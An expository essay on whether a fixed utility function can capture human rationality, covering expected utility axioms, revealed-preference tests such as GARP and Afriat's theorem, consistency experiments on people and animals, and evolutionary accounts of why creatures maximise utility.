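# Can human rationality be captured by a fixed utility function?

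## Utility functions and the argument against them

Decision theory studies how a person's choices fit together with her beliefs and desires. Its central case is choice under uncertainty, such as whether to take a job, have an operation or buy insurance. The standard account, expected utility theory, represents a rational person as someone who assigns a number to each possible outcome and prefers the option with the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability. Some theorists offer this as advice about how to decide, and others as a description of how people do decide.

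Critics often object that human beings are evolved animals who get hungry, fear death, lose their tempers, feel guilty and take risks for their friends, and that much of this behaviour looks sensible even where no single scale of value seems to underlie it. Whether the objection succeeds depends a good deal on what a utility function is, and the modern notion implies much less than the word "utility" suggests.

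### From preference to numbers

The theory starts from preference, a person's ranking of one option above another. A ≽ B means that she ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, she strictly prefers A. If both hold, she is indifferent, written A ~ B.

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the options a person ranks higher get higher numbers. In the simplest kind, ordinal utility, only the order of the numbers matters. If someone ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking just as well as 100, 2 and 1.

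Ordinal numbers only rank outcomes, which is enough for choosing a drink but not for choosing between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. A coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and a toss between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But the theorist can raise the 5 to 10 without changing the order of the four outcomes. The second toss then averages 5 and looks better, though the person has not changed her mind about anything. Comparing gambles therefore requires cardinal utility, in which the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter.

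The idea of averaging utilities is an old one. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, traces it to a puzzle that Nicholas Bernoulli posed in 1728. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Every possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the average payoff (½ × $1, ¼ × $2, ⅛ × $4), so the average is infinite. Yet few people would give up more than a moderate sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. If utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, Machina calculates, a person with $50,000 should value the game at about $9. The quantity she maximises is expected utility:

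EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Here L is a gamble that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, outcome x₂ with probability p₂, and so on, and u(x) is the utility of outcome x.

### The four axioms

Bernoulli assumed that people weight utilities by probabilities. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive this assumption from four conditions, or axioms, on preference alone. Their options are lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. The notation {p A, (1 − p) B} stands for a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

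*Completeness* requires that for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A diner offered soup or salad may prefer the soup, prefer the salad or be indifferent, but the axiom rules out being unable to compare them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that a person must be able to rank two more people in the world learning to read against two more reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers think rationality doesn't require a person to rank options when she has no judgment about how they compare. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other conditions.

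*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who prefers the train to the bus, and the bus to her bicycle, should prefer the train to her bicycle. The philosopher Larry Temkin has questioned this requirement. Suppose a car buyer focuses on speed when comparing the first car with the second, on safety when comparing the second with the third, and on beauty when comparing the first with the third. It is unclear why her three preferences should be transitive. John Broome answers that if the comparison changes how she sees a car, the description of the car should include that change, and if it does not, the car's value should stay the same.

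*Continuity* means that if A ≽ B ≽ C, some probability p makes {p A, (1 − p) C} ~ B. So no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, yet they cross the street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny chance of being killed by a car. As traffic increases, the risk reaches a level at which they are indifferent between crossing and leaving the money, and p is their chance of crossing safely at that level.

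*Independence.* If A ≽ B, then for any C and any p, {p A, (1 − p) C} ≽ {p B, (1 − p) C}. Suppose two friends toss a coin to decide on dinner. On tails they go out for pizza, and on heads they cook either fish or steak, which one of them must choose before the toss. Machina gives the usual defence of independence, which is that the pizza should not affect her choice. If the coin lands tails, her choice makes no difference, and if it lands heads, she faces fish or steak exactly as she would have without the coin. Much of the experimental evidence against the theory has concerned independence since 1953, when the French economist Maurice Allais published gambles on which many people violate it and see nothing foolish in doing so.

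### Finding one utility

If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, her choices among gambles are enough to measure her utilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. The scale is arbitrary, so we can set Cardiff's utility at 1 and Amsterdam's at 0, which leaves only Bangkok's to measure.

Offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. When p is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and when it is close to 0 she takes Bangkok. Continuity says that somewhere in between she is indifferent. Suppose this happens at p = ¾. Then

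u(Bangkok) = ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾

If a small chance of Cardiff had been enough for her to give up Bangkok, Bangkok's utility would have been only slightly higher than Amsterdam's. By independence, the theorist can replace Bangkok with the lottery in any larger gamble, so her answers about simple gambles determine her preferences among complicated ones. For instance, a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam must be worth the same to her as a ⅜ chance of Cardiff, so its utility is ⅜.

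Analysts do the same with money. They assign $0 a utility of 0 and $1,000 a utility of 1, then find the sure sum that a client values as much as a fifty-fifty gamble between the two. If she says $400, then $400 has utility ½. They then use a fifty-fifty gamble between $0 and $400 to find the sum with utility ¼, and one between $400 and $1,000 to find the sum with utility ¾. Machina notes that repeating this enough times traces out the whole utility curve.

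### What the theorem proves

A representation theorem is a proof that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximising some utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique up to the choice of unit and zero point, as a temperature scale is. The traveller's utilities of 0, ¾ and 1 could as well be 1, 4 and 5, because multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 doesn't change how she ranks any two lotteries.

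Readers often take the theorem to settle questions it leaves open, including whether people calculate utilities when they choose. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, distinguishes Bernoulli's theory from von Neumann and Morgenstern's on this point. In Bernoulli's theory, read as psychology, the chooser finds the utility of each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the largest total. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's, she only ranks the lotteries and picks the one she likes best. The theorist introduces the utility function afterwards to describe her choice, and it plays no part in the decision.

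The function does not measure pleasure either. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, used "utility" to mean a physical quantity of pleasure and pain. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, describe how economists dropped that meaning over the half-century to the 1930s, when they recognised that the theory of demand needed the order of a consumer's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two travellers who share every preference, and hence every utility function, though for one the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true and for the other from bad to quite bad.

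The axioms do not require selfishness either. They restrict the pattern of a person's preferences, not their content. A mother who ranks outcomes solely by how her children fare can satisfy all four axioms, and so can a miser.

### Probabilities from preferences

Most real choices do not come with known probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this in 1954 by replacing lotteries with acts. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world that the person cannot control: going for a walk without an umbrella yields a pleasant stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Savage's insight was that preferences over acts give away beliefs. If someone would rather stake a $100 prize on rain tomorrow than on a coin landing heads, she presumably thinks rain more likely than heads. From six axioms, including a close relative of independence, he derived both a utility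 function u and a single probability function P, such that she ranks each act f by

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s)

where the sum runs over the states s, and f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s.

The derivation works only if an outcome is worth the same in every state. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, give the simple counterexample of a fur coat, which is better than a short-sleeved shirt in freezing weather but worse in the heat. They also recount a harder case that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. A man's beloved wife needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks her chances of survival are even. Offered a choice between $100 if she survives and $100 if a coin lands heads, he may well bet on her survival, because money would be almost worthless to him if she died. An observer who inferred his beliefs from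 his bets would wrongly conclude that he thought she was more likely to survive than to die.

Further betting may not resolve this. Suppose one person thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely and values everything the same in both. Another thinks rain is three times as likely as sunshine but values everything a third as much in the rain. They have exactly the same preferences over acts, because the second person's higher probability for rain cancels out her lower utility. Savage's probabilities are unique once the theorist assumes that the weather doesn't affect value. Karni and colleagues regard this as undermining his programme of inferring beliefs from choices, and it is a first sign that attachment and grief can create problems for the theory without making anyone inconsistent.

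### The as-if and mentalist readings

Theorists disagree about what a utility function represents. On the as-if reading, it summarises a pattern of choice and does not describe what goes on in the mind. Milton Friedman and Savage wrote in 1948 that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utility". They thought it irrelevant whether people would report doing so or whether psychologists could find any trace of it. Moscati quotes Itzhak Gilboa and two co-authors saying much the same about consumer theory in 2021. Hodgson's *Altruism and morality* (2025) also cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, for whom economic rationality concerned consequences and not states of mind, and the economist Herbert Gintis, who wrote with Dirk Helbing that the model expresses preferences without explaining them. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, as well as Ken Binmore, go further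 and defend a behaviourist account, whose stricter versions would remove psychological concepts from decision models altogether.

On the mentalist reading, utility measures something real in the person, such as the strength of her desires. Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend this view by appealing to scientific practice. They argue that anyone who accepts a well-established theory should provisionally accept that the things it refers to exist, and that the best theories of economic choice refer to preferences and beliefs. Moscati replies that there is no single well-established theory of choice. Several respectable theories compete, and they posit different mental mechanisms, so a person who believed in all of these mechanisms would contradict herself. He prefers what he calls "as-if mentalism", which keeps psychological concepts in the models without claiming that they correspond to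 anything in the mind.

Okasha (2015) writes in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that philosophers typically take the mentalist view and economists the as-if view. According to Blume and Easley, economists praise the as-if view in their textbooks, but have to assume that people have motives when they explain how a market coordinates the motives of thousands of people.

The choice of reading changes what counts as evidence. A demonstration that fear or anger plays a part in every human decision bears directly on the theory under the mentalist reading, but under the as-if reading it matters only if the resulting choices are also shown to break an axiom. The mentalist, however, cannot tell which function is the real one from its fit with behaviour alone. The optimist about rain and her even-handed twin make the same choices but hold different beliefs. In a draft paper, *Realism and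 representations in decision theory*, the philosopher Edward Elliott makes the general point that representations that determine the same preferences need not be psychologically equivalent.

The meaning of the axioms also depends on how preference is defined. Completeness, for example, is almost guaranteed if preference is just choice, since a person facing two options must end up with one of them. But if preference is a judgment, completeness can fail, because she may pick one option while having no view about which is better.

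### The argument from evolved motives

The argument against fixed utility functions has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Natural selection gave human beings drives and emotions, among them hunger, fear of death, anger, guilt and attachment to others.
2. These drives and emotions guide choice in ways that shift a person's preferences from one occasion to another, or that break one of the axioms.
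3. Choice guided in this way is often rational.
4. So human rationality exceeds what any fixed utility function can express.

Hodgson's essay makes a similar, more recent argument. He objects that utility maximisation assumes a static set of preferences, is not a product of evolution, and leaves out the moral sentiments that evolved in cooperative human groups. His conclusion is milder than line 4. He thinks the framework explains little about why people act but may serve as a starting point for better explanations. He also holds that a utility function can be made to fit any behaviour, and a critic who accepts this will find it hard to argue that guilt or anger breaks the axioms.

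Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but it proves little by itself, since a trait's origin does not show whether acting on it is reasonable. The second premise treats changing preferences and breaking an axiom as the same thing. A man who wants food at noon and sleep at two has changed his preferences, but he may satisfy all four axioms at both times, so his case counts only against a fixed utility function. Breaking an axiom is more serious, because then no utility function, fixed or changing, represents his preferences, at least until someone describes the outcomes in more detail.

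The third premise needs an independent standard of rationality. A defender of the axioms will say that a choice that violates them is irrational for that reason, however natural it may be, so the critic has to show what is good about the choice without assuming that the axioms are wrong. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because emotional choices could often be rational and often violate the axioms without any choice doing both. So the critic needs cases in which the same pattern of choice is rational and violates the axioms, under a fair description of the person's options.

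### Three meanings of "captured"

The claim that a utility function captures human rationality may be descriptive (some function describes the choices that rational people make), psychological (their minds use such a function), or normative (a rational person ought to choose according to one). Almost any combination of these claims can be true while the rest are false.

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed treating organisms from bacteria to bears as if they had utility functions like those in textbooks. If he was right, a utility function can describe what bacteria do, though nobody supposes that bacteria have one in mind. Conversely, a tired shopper may weigh how much she wants each thing but add them up wrongly, so her choices violate the axioms even though she is using something like a utility function. When Savage first saw Allais's gambles, he picked the pair that violates independence.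 Machina reports that, on reflection, Savage decided he had made a mistake. He still regarded expected utility as the standard he should have met, even though it had failed to describe his choices.

Writers on both sides confuse these claims. Blume and Easley point out that some undergraduate textbooks support the descriptive claim that consumers have transitive preferences by arguing that a person with intransitive ones could be led into a string of losing trades. That is a reason to avoid such preferences, but not evidence that people do. Critics make the opposite mistake when they argue that because brains do not compute expected utilities, nobody needs to respect the axioms.

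### Fixed over situations, fixed over a life

"Fixed" is also ambiguous. A function might stay the same from one situation to the next, or it might stay the same over a whole life, and the first is much easier to arrange. One unchanging function can describe someone who likes lemonade in hot weather and cocoa in cold weather, even though he seems to have two rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia does this by including the weather in the outcomes, so that "lemonade in the heat" and "lemonade in the cold" are different outcomes with different utilities. A theorist can try the same with hunger, tiredness or fear. But this makes the list of outcomes longer, and it raises the question of how much detail he can add before the function is compatible with any choice.

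This treatment does not always work for preferences that change over a lifetime. Suppose that a woman of twenty would rather spend her old age in a crowded city than quietly in the country, and at sixty she prefers the reverse. Writing her age into the outcomes does not help, because both rankings are already about her old age. Each ranking may satisfy all four axioms and so have its own utility function, but no single function represents both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not cover such a case, because it applies to one set of preferences and does not assume that the person will still have them next year.

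## Whether a utility function can be made to fit any behaviour

Adding the weather to the outcomes, as with lemonade and cocoa, lets one utility function fit choices that seem to conflict. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson thinks some addition like this can make a function fit any behaviour. If he is right, no evidence about hunger, fear or guilt could count against utility theory, but fitting that evidence would be no achievement either.

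### Hodgson's charge

Hodgson distinguishes the claim that people maximise payoffs, meaning rewards such as money that an experimenter can observe, from the claim that they maximise utility, which nobody can observe. He thinks experiments have refuted the first claim, because people often pass up money. In *Altruism and morality* he imagines someone who takes an option worth $4 over one worth $5. A defender of the theory can say that she still maximised her utility, because the $4 option had some further attraction for her. Perhaps she enjoys losing, or likes to see others win.

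Changed circumstances can also explain how seemingly inconsistent choices fit a utility function. A diner who prefers steak to fish on one visit to a restaurant and fish to steak on the next looks inconsistent, but the steak may have disappointed him, or he may since have seen an alarming television report about mad cow disease. Hodgson notes that the economist Paul Samuelson conceded in 1937 that any observable behaviour might conceivably result from utility maximisation.

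*On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (Hodgson, 2012) extends the argument to transitivity. Suppose an experiment shows someone preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. She made these comparisons at different moments, so a theorist can claim that the Z she compared with Y (Z₁) was not quite the Z she compared with X (Z₂). She then prefers X to Y, Y to Z₁, and Z₂ to X, which is not a circle. Hodgson's general formula is U = f(X, E), where X is what a person consumes and E is everything in her surroundings that might matter to her. Even if f never changes, E is never exactly the same twice, so no series of choices about X can prove that her preferences are inconsistent.

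He objects that people might not be maximising anything, yet no evidence could establish this. He doesn't call the theory a tautology, because it could be false, whereas a triangle has three sides by definition. He compares the testing problem to the Duhem-Quine thesis in the philosophy of science, which holds that no observation tests a hypothesis on its own, because scientists always need further assumptions to derive a prediction from it.

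I think that comparison weakens his case, since the thesis applies to physics as much as to economics. Astronomers once explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it. This would have been a poor excuse had they not looked for the planet and found Neptune. We can check the diner's television report in a similar way, by asking him whether he saw it and finding out whether other viewers gave up beef. A taste for losing that appears in only one experiment is a much worse explanation, though either would save the theory from refutation.

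### Expressing preferences without explaining them

Hodgson mainly criticises Herbert Gintis, who defended utility maximisation but rejected the idea that people are selfish. Gintis found the word "rational" misleading and preferred to speak of a model of "beliefs, preferences, and constraints". He and Dirk Helbing wrote that the model expresses preferences without explaining them, and that it does not imply that a person is trying to maximise utility or anything else.

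Hodgson regards this as giving up on explanation. Ronald Coase made a similar complaint in 1977, that talk of maximising utility gives no insight into why people do what they do. In the same year Amartya Sen pointed out that economists reason in a circle when they explain behaviour by preferences and then define preferences by behaviour. If "she prefers tea" only means that she picks tea, it can't explain why she picked it. Hodgson also argues that the testable predictions Gary Becker claimed to derive from standard assumptions about rationality depend on what Becker added to those assumptions.

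Gintis could accept much of this, since on the as-if reading a utility function only summarises a pattern of choice. But a summary can be wrong even if it does not explain the choices. Hodgson argues that a utility function could never be wrong, and whether he is right depends on whether anyone's choices could be inconsistent.

### Choices that no increasing function fits

Choices can conflict with a utility function once the theorist settles in advance what the options are. Suppose a shopper buys only apples and loaves of bread. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and she buys one apple and two loaves. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she buys two apples and one loaf. She spends 5 each day, though the other day's basket would have cost her only 4. If she always prefers more of either good to less, no fixed utility function fits both purchases.

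| | Cost of 1 apple and 2 loaves | Cost of 2 apples and 1 loaf |
|---|---|---|
| Monday (apple 1, loaf 2) | 5 (she buys this) | 4 |
| Tuesday (apple 2, loaf 1) | 4 | 5 (she buys this) |

On Monday she bought one apple and two loaves, when she could have bought two apples and a loaf for 4 and spent the remaining 1 on a little more of both. If more food is better, the bundle she chose must have the higher utility. By the same reasoning, her purchase on Tuesday means that bundle must have the lower utility, and no function can meet both conditions. She also wasted money, because swapping the two purchases would have given her the same food for 8 instead of 10.

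The argument depends on the assumption that more is better. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant function fits any purchases, since someone who is indifferent between all bundles may pick any of them. Hodgson is therefore right about the bare claim that people maximise some function. The claim becomes testable when the economist adds that the function is increasing, meaning that the shopper prefers more of everything to less. This addition is modest because it leaves open how much she likes apples and whom she is feeding.

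The general test is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. If a person buys bundle A when B costs no more, she reveals a preference for A over B. These preferences can form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Under GARP, if a chain leads from A to C, she must never buy C when A is strictly cheaper. Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function obeys this rule, because breaking it would require the utility of A to be greater than itself.

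In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is more surprising. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous and strictly increasing utility function fits every one of them. The proof looks for a utility level uₜ for each purchase xₜ, together with a positive number λₜ, which we can think of as the worth of an extra unit of money on that occasion. For every pair of purchases these numbers must satisfy

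uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

where pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is the extra amount that bundle xₛ would have cost at the prices of occasion t. For our shopper, each bundle would have cost 1 less than the one she bought. The conditions become u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂, so each utility level has to be lower than the other, and no numbers will work.

Now suppose she had bought more of whichever was cheaper each day: three apples and a loaf on Monday, an apple and three loaves on Tuesday. Each purchase costs 5, and would have cost 7 on the other day. The numbers now exist, and Afriat's method yields a utility function, which for a apples and b loaves is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. Both purchases have a utility of 5, and nothing else she could have bought for 5 on either day has a higher utility.

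With three or more goods, an economist can also see which assumption has failed. With two goods, any inconsistency includes a pair of purchases that contradict each other, as our shopper's first two did. With three, a person's choices can form a longer cycle even though no two of them conflict directly. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses three-way budgets to separate these cases. A direct conflict between two purchases counts against completeness, while a longer cycle without one is compatible with complete preferences, but not if they are also transitive.

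### A test on 1,182 Dutch adults

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave such a test to 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. In each of 25 online rounds, the computer drew a line on a graph and the participant picked a spot on it, which divided a budget of points between a blue account and a red one. The slope of the line set the trade-off, so an extra blue point might mean two fewer red ones. Each account had an even chance of being the one that counted, and points in the other were worth nothing. Afterwards the computer picked one round at random and paid a euro for every four points.

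A cautious person can satisfy GARP by splitting the points evenly, and a bold one by putting everything in the cheaper account. The researchers also measured how badly people violated GARP. The score is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which the violations disappear, so a person with no violations scores 1. Our shopper's first pair of purchases would score 0.8, because the alternative on each day cost four-fifths of what she spent.

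Choi and colleagues found that 269 people, or 22.8% of the sample, never violated GARP, and that 45.2% scored above 0.95. The average score was 0.881, which means budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the violations. To find out how demanding the test was, they simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random. All of them violated GARP, and their average score was 0.659.

More than three-quarters of the real participants made choices that no increasing function of the two payouts fits exactly. Most of them were still much closer to consistent than if they had chosen at random. Neither result was guaranteed, which counts against the claim that a utility function can be made to fit any behaviour.

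Hodgson can answer that E changed between rounds. Choi and colleagues consider much the same possibility. If a hidden factor enters a participant's utility and stays fixed, her choices will still satisfy GARP, but if it varies, they may not. A defender could therefore fit a utility function to every inconsistent participant by supposing that her tastes shifted at the right moments, but he would need a new shift for each violation, in people repeating one simple task. Choi and colleagues also mention miscalculation, slips in carrying out a choice, and rough rules people adopt for complicated problems, and these seem to me better explanations.

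The scores also varied with age, averaging 0.920 for people under 35 and 0.843 for those 65 or over. Among households with similar income, education and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more wealth. This is only a correlation, but we would not expect it if the scores reflected nothing but passing changes of taste.

### Tests in the supermarket

Hodgson's worry about the diner is more serious over long periods. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) analysed a year of barcode records from 1,664 Danish households, which shopped on about 130 days each. They estimate that inconsistent buying cost the average household around half of its day-to-day budget. Shoppers who reported stress or anxiety were more consistent than others in similar material circumstances, perhaps because worry made them attend to prices,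 though the data can't show this. Crawford and Pless argue that the inconsistency can't be just an artefact of the records, because then it would not be related to people's feelings.

I am cautious about the figure of one half. Over a year a family may tire of rye bread, start a diet or have guests, and a test that assumes fixed tastes will count the resulting changes as waste. The data also lack 98% of the relevant prices, because a household's scanner records a product's price only when the household buys it.

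It is also unclear whether consistency is a single trait. Choi and colleagues took the link with wealth as evidence of an ability that applies across different kinds of decisions. But Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, found no correlation between consistency in supermarket purchases and consistency in risky choices in an experiment. They did find a moderate correlation between scores on different experimental tasks, and they suggest that consistency may be a set of separate skills.

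Some tests are also too easy to pass. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) begin with two budgets and two goods, where 82% of the possible combinations of choices satisfy GARP. Adding a third good raises this to 95%. They prove that if the number of purchases is fixed and relative prices keep varying, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. To violate GARP, a person must spend heavily on goods with particular price changes. Someone who spends at random across hundreds of goods will rarely do this, much as hundreds of coin tosses will rarely come out nearly all heads.

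This limits the reply to Hodgson. Even when the description of the options is fixed, almost any behaviour will pass the test if there are many goods and few purchases. We therefore also need to know that random choices would probably fail, as they always did in the Dutch experiment. How much detail a theorist may fairly include in the description of the options is a separate problem, and feelings such as regret make it harder.

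### Fruit flies and mice

Biologists have run similar tests on animals. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) offered male flies a choice between two females from ten inbred lines, covering all 45 pairings. They report that 95% of the trios of lines were transitive, meaning that the males' preferences among the three did not form a circle. Random choice would produce about 75%, since two of the eight possible results for a trio are circular. The figure was 95% again in a repeat of the experiment, and 99% with males from an unrelated strain.

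However, the researchers tested each male only once, so they didn't observe a transitive preference in any individual fly. Group results can't establish individual transitivity, because a majority can have a consistent ranking even when some individuals don't. The reverse is also possible, since three voters with transitive rankings can produce a circular majority. The researchers think the close agreement between the two strains makes individual transitivity likely. The females also influenced the results, because some lines were more willing to mate than others. When the researchers corrected for this statistically, the transitive share fell to 88%.

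Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017), in *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, measured the preferences of 15 individual mice in a cage with four water dispensers that recognised each mouse by a radio tag. In one experiment the dispensers gave drops of different sizes, from 6 to 22 microlitres. In another they gave equal drops with different probabilities, from 20% to 80%. Mice keep sampling every dispenser, so the researchers used the share of visits as the measure of preference. They found no violation of transitivity, and adding a worse third option did not change the relative preference between the other two.

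These comparisons were easy because more water is better than less, so a thirsty mouse needs little more than the ability to tell the amounts apart. Rivalan and colleagues cite violations of the standard consistency conditions in cats, birds, insects and even single-celled organisms, and report that with one exception these arose when the options differed in several respects, such as delay and probability. Some apparent violations may be due to the animal's condition. An animal may take a small meal at once when it is low on energy, but prefer to wait for a larger one when its reserves are high. Hodgson has this kind of change in circumstances in mind, but an experimenter can control when the animal eats and see whether the inconsistency goes away.

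### What consistency reveals about motives

Hodgson's charge is therefore too strong as a claim about consistency, since people and animals can be inconsistent, but it still holds as a claim about motives. Afriat's theorem shows only that some utility function fits, and usually many do. Our shopper's second pair of purchases (three apples and a loaf, then an apple and three loaves) also fits a utility of roughly a^0.37 + b^0.37. With this function she would rather have four apples and one loaf than two of each, whereas with the earlier one she is indifferent. More purchases would narrow the range of functions but leave some questions open. As *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) explains, purchases that fit a utility function under which people always want something more will also fit a concave one, in which extra amounts add less and less. So data of this kind cannot show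 that her utility is not concave.

Even if we knew the exact function, we would not know why she buys the food. She may like it, be feeding a neighbour's children, or have a habit of filling her basket as cheaply as she can. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a participant who always puts every point in the blue account has a perfect score, because he acts as if he were maximising the blue payout. Yet each account is equally likely to count, and on many rounds he puts everything in the more expensive one. In the experiment itself, 29 people almost always chose the same end of the line. They may have liked one colour, misunderstood the instructions or wanted to finish quickly, and their scores would be the same in each case. To find out which, the researchers would have to ask them or change the task. They could, for instance, swap the colours and see whether the same people followed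 the colour or stayed at the same end of the line.

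## What natural selection gives a creature to maximise

Evolutionary economists study motives by asking which ones would have led a creature to leave the most descendants, rather than by starting from a person's choices. They also ask whether a creature with those motives would be maximising anything. If it would, evolved drives such as hunger need not count against utility theory, because they could be part of the utility function.

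### Fitness and utility

Fitness and utility are easy to confuse because theorists speak of maximising both. An organism's fitness is the number of offspring it can be expected to contribute to later generations. Its utility function, if it has one, describes what it prefers. A couple who use contraception may be doing what they prefer while lowering their fitness.

Natural selection can also spread behaviour without anyone preferring anything. The review *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha* gives the example of a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*. At the end of each day, some workers seal the nest from the outside and die in the cold overnight. Their sisters are more likely to live as a result, so the habit could have spread whether or not the ants have a goal.

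### Why a rule for every situation will not do

Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) explains why selection might still have produced creatures that act on preferences. It uses Ken Binmore's metaphor of nature as the owner of a firm and the individual as its manager. The manager knows the daily business better, so the owner sets rewards and leaves most decisions to the manager. No one sets the rewards in evolution, but selection has a similar effect because individuals whose rewards suit their surroundings leave more descendants.

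Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, work this out for a forager who needs several foods and can look for each in several places. Her rate of reproduction is

λ(π₁p₁, π₂p₂, …)

where πᵢ is the share of her time she spends on food i, and pᵢ is her chance of finding it where she looks.

Suppose she needs fish and roots, and λ is the square root of the product of the two amounts. Her chance of finding roots is 0.4. Her chance of catching fish is 0.6 at the river and 0.3 at the lake, so she does best to fish at the river and divide her time equally between fish and roots, which gives λ = √(0.3 × 0.2), or about 0.24. Then the river silts up and her chance there falls to 0.1. If she moves to the lake, λ is about 0.17, whereas a creature with an inborn rule to fish at the river would manage only 0.10.

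Fish move too quickly for selection to fix a habit of fishing at the river, as it could have if the river had been the best place for thousands of generations. The forager can see where the fish have gone, but she can't easily see that she also needs roots, because a poor diet may take years to harm her. Her ancestors' lives provide much better evidence of that need, since those with a taste for a mixed diet had more children. In the model, the ideal utility function is λ itself, and she does best when selection has fixed her tastes and left her to decide where to look and for how long.

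A utility function is also compact. Robson points out that an animal with a separate instruction for every pair of N possible meals would need N(N − 1)/2 instructions. If it instead assigns each meal a utility, it needs only N numbers and the ability to pick the larger of two. For 100 meals, that is 4,950 instructions compared with 100 numbers.

He compares the result to the chess program Deep Blue, which could search only a few moves ahead, so it scored positions by the pieces left and where they stood. A queen matters in chess only because it helps a player to win, but a player who can't foresee the end of the game needs some way to value the queen. Food could be valuable to an animal in the same way.

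### Why people want food and not offspring

If only offspring count in the end, selection might have made people want nothing else. One difficulty is that nobody has enough children to learn reliably which way of life produces more. Robson and Robalino imagine two ways of life. The first gives two offspring with probability ⅔ and one with probability ⅓, and the second reverses these probabilities. Someone who tries each once, adopts whichever produced more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tie will choose the worse one a third of the time.

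A person born with a taste for the better way of life makes no such mistake. She averages 5/3 offspring, while the experimenter averages 14/9 once he has settled on a way of life. If the two types began in equal numbers, hers would be about twice as numerous as his after ten generations.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a different explanation. If people understood exactly how their actions lead to descendants, they would do best to care only about descendants, and a liking for food would just distort their decisions. But random mutation is very unlikely to produce a person who knows, for instance, that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and much more likely to produce one who enjoys sex a little more.

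In their model, someone decides whether to accept an option, such as a meal. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and its probability is p if she eats and q if she doesn't. She has only rough information about these probabilities, which she uses to form an estimate δ of p − q. Success has a utility of 1 and eating has a utility of y, so she eats if δ + y > 0. The best value of y corrects her error in the cases where she would otherwise choose wrongly.

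Suppose that when she estimates the difference at δ, the true difference averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. Eating is then worthwhile whenever δ is above −0.2, so the best y is 0.2. If her estimates were less informative, and the true difference averaged 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best y would be 1, and she would eat almost regardless of what she believed. Samuelson and Swinkels think blinking is like this. Hardly anyone can resist blinking for more than a few seconds, and people rarely have good evidence that they should.

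The strength of a taste therefore depends on people's ignorance as well as the value of what they want. Luis Rayo and Robson reach a similar conclusion in their work on why people care about more than offspring. A person who enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate taste for courtship.

It is less clear how a desire for status evolved, and in 2001 Robson thought economists still lacked a definitive account. There is some evidence that people have this desire, though. Robson and Robalino note that the big prizes that tempt people to gamble grow as a society gets richer. We would expect this if gamblers hope to overtake their neighbours, whereas the prizes should shrink if people cared only about their own wealth.

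### The salad beside the steak

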